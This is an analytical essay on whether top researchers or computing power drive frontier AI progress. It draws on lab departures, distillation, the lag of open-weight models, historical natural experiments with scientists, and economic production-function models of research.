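OpenAI is a test of what happens when a lab loses top researchers. By late 2024, only three of its eleven founders remained. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, had left to start another company, and John Schulman had gone to Anthropic. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and later founded Thinking Machines. If frontier progress depended on a few irreplaceable people, these departures should have caused OpenAI to fall behind.

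OpenAI remained a leading lab after senior researchers left. It released the first reasoning models in the month that Murati left, and two years later it and Anthropic held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's index. Work on reasoning had begun before some of the departures, so the later models are better evidence of how OpenAI performed without the people who left. OpenAI could promote experienced people such as Jakub Pachocki, who took over as chief scientist, and it had the money to hire replacements. Zegart and Johnston found 265 authors on its o1 report, so even the loss of a dozen senior people left a large team.

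The history of Anthropic makes the departures look more damaging. A group of OpenAI researchers left to found it in 2021, and by October 2026 its best model was a point ahead of OpenAI's. OpenAI survived the loss but gained a competitor it might not otherwise have had. A small group of experienced people may therefore matter more to a new lab trying to reach the frontier than to an established one trying to stay there. Anthropic's founders also needed billions of dollars from investors, and their reputation probably helped them raise it.

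### Whether talent can make up for a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay examines whether a lab with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete with them. It considers three ways: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because doubling everyone's efficiency would leave the gap at tenfold.

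**Inventing.** A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for savings. A smaller lab can also afford more risk, because a failed training run costs it less. DeepSeek's V2 model, for example, cut training costs by 42.5% compared with the company's previous model, which made each unit of compute do about 1.7 times as much work. To make up a tenfold gap, a lab would need more than four improvements of that size that its competitors didn't have:

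1.74 × 1.74 × 1.74 × 1.74 ≈ 9

DeepSeek published its methods, so richer labs could use them too. Those labs can also test more ideas, and some improvements save more compute at larger scales.

Epoch AI also thinks richer labs probably have better researchers, partly because they pay more. Junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for lower prices in China. This pay gap is weak evidence about quality, since most of DeepSeek's staff might not want to move abroad for any salary they were likely to be offered.

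A lab can copy other labs by learning from their published papers, from their former employees, or from seeing that something is possible. Copying takes time. Even if engineers understood a new model on the day of its release, they might need three months to train their own, and the leading lab would keep improving during those months. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Z.ai also suggests that they can't just follow a known recipe. Richer labs can copy too, especially from open-weight models.

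Developers often use the term *distillation* for training their own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. It can work with little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (pieces of words), to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude in this way, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens.

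The results of distillation depend on the subject and the size of the new model. A distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% in mathematics, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold but not tenfold. Labs still have to do their own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning, and the leading labs can refuse to sell access to their best models.

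Distillation is the most promising of the three for a poorer lab and depends least on exceptional researchers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using it more widely and that this could weaken the effect of American chip controls. A Chinese model's high score is therefore partly a product of American research and compute, as well as the talent of the people who trained it.

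### The gap in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the best available estimate of the gap. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common scale. The lag is the number of days between that date and the release of the weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
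|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of about four months. These figures measure the lag of open-weight models, not of China as a whole. If a Chinese company has a stronger private model, the national gap is smaller, but American labs also have unreleased models.

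A three-month lag may seem to refute Epoch AI's argument, but a rough calculation suggests that the two agree. If compute grows threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, the frontier's effective compute grows 30-fold. At that rate it grows tenfold in about eight months, so a lab with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would be eight months behind. In three months, it grows only about 2.3-fold:

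10 (compute gap) ÷ 2.3 (remaining gap) ≈ 4

On these assumptions, a lab that is only three months behind has made up a factor of about four through better methods, copying and distillation. This is close to Epoch AI's guess that a poorer lab can narrow the gap several-fold but not close it. The factor ranges from about three to six if efficiency grows between 2-fold and 50-fold a year. The estimate also assumes that Moonshot has a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI's comparison used MiniMax and Z.ai, and Moonshot may have more compute than they do.

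Test scores may also make the gap look smaller than it is. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index, but 12 points behind on the new version, which relies mostly on private questions. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen, so training aimed at well-known tests may explain part of the smaller gap on the previous version. The new tests are also harder, which leaves the strongest models more room to pull ahead.

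American companies' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that compute decides everything. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet its Ergo model was almost six months behind at release. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 2 points lower than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two companies may not have given their models as much compute as they could have, but both could afford far more than Moonshot. A large supply of chips seems necessary to lead the field, but it isn't enough.

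The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Because the staff would stay the same, this comes closer than most evidence to isolating how much the team's progress depends on compute. But it is a forecast, reporters got it from unnamed sources, and it describes an extreme case.

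Slower releases alone would noticeably increase the lag. If each new model came out 64 days behind, a company releasing one every six months would be about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, the average would be about eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a similar upper figure of nine months for Chinese labs in general.

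### The choice of cases

Analysts study DeepSeek and Moonshot because they succeeded, and Meta because it spent so much. Many other start-ups have had able researchers, and some had founders with American doctorates, but hardly anyone studies the teams whose models nobody used. If most teams as good as DeepSeek's failed, its success would owe more to money, timing or luck than a study of its staff alone could show.

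A fairer comparison would take every lab founded in a given year, record its staff, funding and chips at the start, and see how its models ranked three years later. There would be a few dozen labs at most, and the best-funded would usually have the best-known founders. Statistical estimates of the returns to researchers and compute also rely on too few independent cases.

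## Sudden gains and losses of scientists in history

The clearest evidence of what scientists contribute comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the research determines who comes or goes. Nazi Germany is the best-known case. On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the government passed a law that expelled Jews and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most professors belonged. German universities dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers in 1933 and 1934. A department's losses depended on whom it had hired years earlier, not on whether its research was improving or declining.

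Economists usually measure the effect of such an event using *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a similar, unaffected group. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as the Depression, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

### Teachers and colleagues

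*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to measure how much professors matter to their doctoral students. The Nazi government removed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. They were 18% of the profession but had produced 47% of its research in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin 5 of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost nobody. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, one of the most influential mathematicians of the time, how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more. Filling the posts took years, partly because the German states didn't want to pay a pension and a new salary for the same chair.

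Waldinger followed all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938, comparing students at departments that had dismissals with students at departments that had none. In some affected departments, the professors who left had fewer citations than those who stayed, so the average quality of the faculty rose while its size fell. This variation helps separate the effect of a department's quality from that of its size. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, measured by citations to the professors' earlier work.

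| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of a better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any work cited | 30% | +16 points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Every outcome improves by about half. But the data cover only students who finished, so they miss anyone who gave up after losing a supervisor. Many of those who finished after 1933 had lost their supervisor partway through a dissertation, so some of the effect may come from the disruption and not from weaker teaching afterwards.

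By contrast, Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) found no evidence that scientists who stayed became less productive when their department lost people, even outstanding ones. The study followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Its data end five years after the law, so it could have missed a slow decline. A working-paper version adds that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. Waldinger's explanation for the difference between colleagues and students is that established scientists have a professional network outside their own university, and students don't yet have one.

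*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) also tests how much co-authors matter, using 112 academic stars who died young and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was greatest among people who worked on similar ideas, and depended less on whether they had shared a building or a social circle with the star. This fits Waldinger's result that losing a brilliant collaborator harms a scientist's work much more than losing a brilliant neighbour. The 5 to 8% fall is still small compared with the effect on German students.

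Losing a professor probably hurts students more than colleagues because students get several things from a professor at once. A good supervisor chooses a problem that a beginner can solve, teaches methods that aren't in any textbook yet and writes the letter that leads to a first job. An established scientist already has problems to work on, methods and a job. The benefit to a student can also last a whole career, whereas a colleague's help may improve only the papers they discuss.

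Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied a modern parallel, the AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students from universities that lost professors founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the university lost tenured professors or specialists in deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the founders had learned less about AI.

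Those professors chose to leave, so the study is weaker evidence than the German ones. A hiring boom that draws professors into industry may also lead students to take jobs instead of founding companies. Gofman and Jin tested for events affecting a whole city or university and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result. Start-ups are also an indirect measure of research, and counting them leaves out what the professors achieved at their new employers.

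### People and buildings

German universities also lost laboratories and offices to Allied bombing in the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of these losses with those of losing scientists. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the decline persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the decline did not last.

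A department could suffer for decades even though the colleagues left behind were as productive as before. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013), summarising this work, explains that the affected departments hired weaker scientists afterwards. Good scientists want to join good departments, and it takes good scientists to recognise promising candidates. A university with enough money can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but money alone may not bring a department back to its old level once it has lost its leaders.

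The comparison between losing people and losing buildings has limits. Ten per cent of a department's staff may not cost the same as ten per cent of its buildings, and the two losses happened about a decade apart under very different conditions. Much of the work also needed little equipment, so a mathematician, for example, could continue in a borrowed room.

Research on accidents gives more weight to equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that scientists who lost specialised equipment to explosions, fires or floods had a substantial and persistent fall in output. Unlike a bombed lecture hall, a collection of samples or a purpose-built instrument may take years to replace, or be irreplaceable. The harder a person or machine is to replace, the longer the effect of the loss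 seems to last.

### Newcomers and the posts open to them

Many of the scientists whom Germany dismissed moved to the United States. Moser and colleagues measured what the United States gained from them in chemistry, where inventors patent much of their work. They traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities and found that the Nazis had dismissed 93, of whom 26 went on to work in the United States. American patent officials sort inventions into classes, and the researchers compared the 60 classes that contained a patent by one of these 26 émigrés with 106 classes that contained patents by other German chemists but none by the émigrés.

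After 1933, American inventors' patents rose from 149.3 to 287.3 a year in the average émigré class, and from 218.4 to 248.6 in the average comparison class:

(287.3 − 149.3) − (248.6 − 218.4) = 138.0 − 30.2 = 107.8

These counts leave out the émigrés' own patents. Moser and colleagues estimate 75.4 extra patents per class each year, an increase of 31%, after adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements among companies to share patents.

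Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate using the fields in which dismissed chemists held patents before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for the American market. This gave an increase of 71%. The figure may be higher partly because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising American jobs. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the leading biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

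The 26 professors alone are unlikely to have caused an effect this large. An extra 75.4 patents a year in each of 60 classes adds up to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per émigré professor, although this total counts some patents more than once because they belong to several classes. The professors' arrival is probably a proxy for a much larger migration. About 2,400 academics were among the German Jewish refugees in America, and Moser and colleagues found that more junior chemists patented in the same fields. Other refugees may therefore have produced some of the extra "American" patents. Many of the yearly effects are also no longer statistically significant if each class is allowed its own long-term trend.

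The arrivals did not make existing inventors in those fields more productive. Most of the increase came from people new to the fields, the majority of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' co-inventors and the co-inventors' own partners remained active through the 1950s.

American mathematics had a similar influx sixty years later, but with a much less favorable result. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied 336 Soviet mathematicians who settled in the United States after 1992. Between 1978 and 1991, the median émigré published 13 papers and the median American published 3.

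During decades of isolation, Soviet mathematicians had come to specialise in different fields from Americans. Soviet authors published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. An American statistician would have noticed little when the Soviets arrived, while a specialist in differential equations suddenly faced many new ideas and competitors. Borjas and Doran used each American's earlier papers to measure how much their work overlapped with Soviet research, then compared mathematicians with high and low overlap.

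Borjas and Doran estimate that a complete overlap reduced an American mathematician's output by 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, about a third of the average. That is an extreme case, because nobody's work overlaps completely. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest overlap was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is complete. In a second calculation, which is easier to interpret, they compared the number of papers Americans published in the 1990s with the number predicted if their careers had followed the earlier pattern.

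| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The most exposed Americans published about a fifth less than expected. The total number of papers, including the émigrés', was almost what it would have been if the émigrés had not come, and the small difference was within statistical error. Over the longer period to 2008, the total was slightly above the prediction, again within statistical error.

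The main reason is probably that the number of research posts hardly changed. The leading American departments had 3,740 full-time faculty with doctorates in the 1990–91 academic year and 3,613 four years later. Hiring a Soviet mathematician therefore often meant not hiring an American, which economists call *displacement*. Some of the displaced Americans moved to lower-ranked universities with more teaching, and others left academic research for jobs such as financial modelling on Wall Street. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the losses tended to be larger where more émigrés had settled, which supports this explanation. But competition for space in journals also played a part, and it could hurt mathematicians even in countries where no Soviets had moved.

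Here too, students of the émigrés were more productive over their careers than other students at the same universities. But students of Americans working in Soviet-style fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

Paper counts may understate what America gained. A Soviet specialist's theorem may have been more valuable than the one it displaced, and citations rose slightly, though again within statistical error. Mathematicians who left for banks or software companies may also have done useful work that doesn't appear in mathematics journals. On the other hand, many of the displaced Americans were young, and nobody can know what they would otherwise have proved.

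Existing researchers gained little from the newcomers in either chemistry or mathematics. The totals differed because chemistry could expand. Companies could hire more chemists, and the patent office doesn't limit how many inventions it accepts. This explanation rests on two studies that used different measures and covered events sixty years apart, so other differences between the fields may also matter.

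A shortage of posts can waste talent before a career begins. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later on. But contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries with the same score.

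This isn't a natural experiment, because no event moved anyone from one group to the other. Students from poor countries may have chosen medicine or engineering because these paid better. Contestants from rich countries have also often had more coaching, so an equal score from a poorer country could mean greater talent, and the figures would then understate the waste.

### When a star leaves a field

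The death of a star scientist hurts collaborators but seems to help other scientists in the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose stars survived. After the death, collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more (8.6% more, according to the working paper). The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

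Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive and leading the field. A star's allies often review papers and grant applications, and Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers entered mainly where the people left behind had less power to keep them out. The gains were therefore uneven, and a field whose surviving leaders formed a tight group could stay closed after the star died.

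The result suggests that a star scientist's effect on a field can change over a career, from starting new lines of research to keeping the field from changing. It doesn't mean that science would do better without its best people, because stars have already made most of their major discoveries by the time they dominate a field, and the study measures only what happens afterwards.

### Tension between the United States and China

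Political pressure can reduce what scientists produce even if they stay where they are. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties, mostly to China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when papers were weighted by their impact.

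The comparison is good because both groups had foreign partners. But the data include the first two years of the pandemic, when China's borders were almost closed. This could have harmed work with Chinese partners even without any investigations.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of that problem for students by comparing 2016 with 2019. Over those years, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The paper also estimates that hostility towards China lowered the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6%. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not seem to fall.

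These effects are small compared with the German ones, as expected when most scientists kept their jobs. A count of authors by workplace would not show any of the lost output, because nobody had moved. The studies cover science in general or medicine, and a company lab that doesn't rely on federal grants would face much less of this pressure.

### How far the results apply to frontier AI

The scientists in most of these studies chose their own problems, needed little equipment and published what they found. Frontier labs differ on all three points, and each difference changes how these findings apply to AI research.

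Colleagues at a frontier lab work on the same training run, so they are more like co-authors than like professors in the same department. The 5 to 8% decline among stars' collaborators is therefore a better guide to what happens when a lab loses an important researcher than Waldinger's finding that colleagues didn't suffer. A large company can also spread one person's knowledge among several people, which may be why OpenAI stayed near the front after most of its founders left. Losing a whole team at once, as Göttingen did when it lost more than half of its mathematicians, would be more serious. The lasting damage after the dismissals came through hiring, and a lab that loses its reputation among researchers could also have trouble hiring.

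At frontier AI labs, new researchers probably compete with their colleagues for chips more than for jobs. The labs have been growing so fast that a new researcher rarely takes someone else's post, but chips for experiments are limited at any given moment. If a company hires a famous team and gives it a tenth of the cluster, other teams have less computing power until more chips arrive. The total number of good ideas might then rise very little at first, much as the total number of mathematics papers hardly changed in the 1990s. At American universities, where the number of new federal grants has recently fallen, an influx of AI researchers would probably displace others from their jobs.

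The fourfold difference between losing people and losing buildings shouldn't be applied to chips. Compute takes a far larger share of a frontier lab's budget than laboratories took of a German department's, and a borrowed room can't replace the chips needed to test a large model. The importance of replacement may still carry over. A rich American lab that lost a tenth of its chips could rent others within months, so the loss would be painful but short. A Chinese lab under export controls might not be able to replace them at any price, so its loss could last as long as the German universities' loss of people, or longer.

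Secrecy changes who benefits when a researcher moves. After 1933, mathematicians in Germany could still read their former colleagues' published work. A frontier lab's unpublished methods spread mainly when people change jobs, so a move can speed up overall progress but take away the first lab's advantage. Outsiders have less chance to renew the field than they had in the life sciences, because they can't read the leading work or afford to repeat it. New ideas that a lab's leaders reject are more likely to reach the frontier when employees leave and raise money for their own lab, as Anthropic's founders did.

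The Manhattan Project is the closest historical match to a frontier lab. Émigré physicists formed its core, and it relied on large teams, costly equipment and strict secrecy. It is also the hardest case to measure. Moser and colleagues left physics out of their study because the work was often classified and the physicists rarely patented it.

These studies are also of limited use for predicting the next few years, because the effects they measured were slow to develop. The émigré chemists' effect on American patents was strongest in the 1950s and early 1960s, two decades or more after most of them arrived, while the leading AI model changes several times a year. The largest and most reliable effects in these studies come from training new researchers, which is slow. The recent fall in new computer science doctoral students at American universities will therefore take years to affect the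 labs. It will affect universities for longer, because some of the missing students would have taught the next generation.

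## Economic models of researchers and computing power

The historical studies show what scientists contributed when equipment was cheap. At a frontier lab, an extra researcher's value also depends on how much compute they can use and whether clever work can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists study this with a *production function*, a formula that relates inputs such as researchers and compute to an output, in this case better algorithms.

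### The research production function

Most versions adapt a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it like this:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency. F is research effort, which a lab produces from L researchers and K units of experimental compute. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.

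φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. A lab can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, for example.

λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. If it is 1, doubling research effort doubles the yearly improvement. If it is lower, doubling the effort less than doubles the improvement, perhaps because two teams test the same idea without knowing it.

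A second formula combines the researchers and the compute:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Below 1, a lab with a fixed amount of compute approaches a ceiling, however many researchers it hires. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

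### A worked example

Suppose a lab starts with K = 1 and L = 1, a compute weight of 0.6 and no parallelisation penalty. The weight is illustrative but reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's weight at the margin equals its share of spending, and in the 2024 estimate they cite, researchers account for about a third of spending.

If the elasticity is 2.58, then ρ is 0.612 and doubling the researchers gives:

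(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2^0.612)^(1/0.612) ≈ 1.37

The table shows research effort after this and other changes, as a multiple of what it was before.

| Change | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more researchers | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Twice the researchers | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| 36% fewer researchers | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ten times the compute | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
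| Twice as much of both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The elasticity hardly matters for small changes, since 10% more researchers adds 3 or 4% to research effort in every column. For large changes, it matters mainly if it is close to zero. Values of 1 and 2.58 give similar results when the number of researchers doubles.

If researchers and compute are strong complements, gains and losses of people have very unequal effects. With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the staff adds only 6%, but losing 36% of them cuts research effort by 29%. (Researchers of Chinese origin make up about 36% of the top researchers working in the United States.)

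The example also starts with the two inputs in balance. If the lab instead started with two units of compute and one of researchers, then at an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the researchers would multiply its effort by about 1.8 instead of 1.06. Strong complementarity would therefore make researchers most valuable where chips are plentiful. A country with many researchers and few chips would gain much more from extra chips than from extra researchers.

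A parallelisation penalty shrinks every gain. If λ is 0.5, yearly improvement rises only with the square root of research effort. Doubling the researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.17, 1.15 or 1.03, and multiplying compute by ten speeds it up by a factor of 2.4, 2.0 or 1.05. Doubling both speeds it up by a factor of only 1.41.

### From research effort to months

If φ is below 1, hiring more researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. The larger team uses up the easier ideas sooner and growth drifts back towards its old rate, but the technology remains more advanced than it would have been without the extra researchers.

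The size of that lead depends on how quickly research effort is growing everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that it triples every year. Suppose one lab always has twice as many researchers as another and the same compute. With an elasticity of 1, the larger lab has 1.32 times the smaller lab's research effort. The smaller lab reaches that level about three months later, so in the long run its algorithms are about three months behind.

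The same calculation gives a lead of less than three weeks if the elasticity is 0.1. Ten times the compute gives a lead of about 15 months at an elasticity of 1, not counting the larger models the lab could train with it. Losing 36% of its researchers would put a lab two to four months behind, depending on the elasticity. All these figures assume that researchers are equally good and that labs don't copy from each other. Copying would shorten the leads.

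### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 firm-years, each covering one lab in one year. Their method relies on changes in prices. A lab that wants to keep costs down buys more of whichever input has become cheaper, and it shifts further if the two inputs are easy to swap. In the model, the relationship is:

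ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The slope of a line through the data is therefore the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated a slope of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are easy to substitute for each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over the decade, and labs bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of spending.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier, and that these grow as frontier models do. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows eightfold, a trial at a hundredth of that run's size costs four times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do with something they can't replace. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't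 allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Almost the same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed the answer completely.

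This test is weakened by its data on research compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to estimate because labs rarely publish it. They used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the true ratio were different but constant, the test's two estimates would stay the same, because only the constant term would change. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

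Assuming a fixed ratio weakens the second version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run never changes, but the method depends on changes in that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest a very different ratio, with less than a tenth of the research budget going to final runs, though the two sources probably define training differently.

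Other figures also involve guesswork. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49. Another way of pricing compute lowers it to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check.

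*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes a central value of 0.61 from an existing model of AI's economic effects and allows values from 0 to 0.83. These numbers rely heavily on studies of other industries, so they aren't much firmer evidence about AI labs.

Some forecasts leave out researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. They forecast the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length. Under the slowdown in spending that OpenAI has projected, they forecast that agents will reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

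The model's fit to past data is no evidence that researchers are unimportant. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the formula and find that the forecast stays the same as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates, as they roughly have.

### How much of the progress came from ideas

In the production function, every gain in efficiency comes from research effort. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that some of the gain comes from larger training runs. In small-scale experiments, they tested changes such as new ways to adjust a model's parameters during training or to keep track of word order. Most of these made the model less than twice as efficient. The improvements also overlapped, so together they produced a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain obtained by multiplying their separate effects.

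Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the amount of compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023:

352 (move to the Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

They divided the credit using logarithms because the gains multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. By this measure, the first two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The original estimate of 22,000-fold is about 6.5 times the reconstructed gain.

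The benefits of both big changes depend on scale. At the scale of 2017, the design that the Transformer replaced needed about 77 times as much compute to perform equally well. At the scale of 2023, it needed several hundred times as much. The gap widened without any new invention because the Transformer's advantage grew as labs used more compute. As their training runs grew, models of a fixed modern type would seem to become 63% more efficient every year if measured against the old design, but would show no improvement against an ordinary Transformer.

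Tadepalli collects several estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The central figures are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. If larger training runs produced part of the gain in language models, the language model figure overstates the researchers' contribution.

The second big change shows that labs may need compute to find an idea as well as to benefit from it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that labs should increase model size and training data at the same rate. Later work attributed OpenAI's mistake partly to the small scale of its experiments. An idea whose benefits depend on scale can also look unimpressive in a small trial, so a talented academic with four GPUs might test the right idea and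 drop it.

However, this doesn't mean that researchers contributed little, since people still had to find both changes. Logarithms can divide the gain between inventions, but not between an invention and the compute that made it valuable. To judge what the inventors contributed, one would need to know how long others would have taken to find the same idea, which the experiments don't show. If another team would have found it a year later, the inventors brought progress forward by a year.

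Cunningham and colleagues also object that labs may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Estimates based on past progress would then overstate how much a chip shortage would slow future progress.

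The extrapolation also starts from very small models, with at most about 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data, and their account stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### The case that compute matters less

The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case against a hard limit from compute. It mainly considers what would happen if AI systems supplied almost unlimited research labour, but several of its arguments also apply to human researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with the ceilings that the production function implies when the elasticity is below 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

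| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up with unlimited researchers and fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

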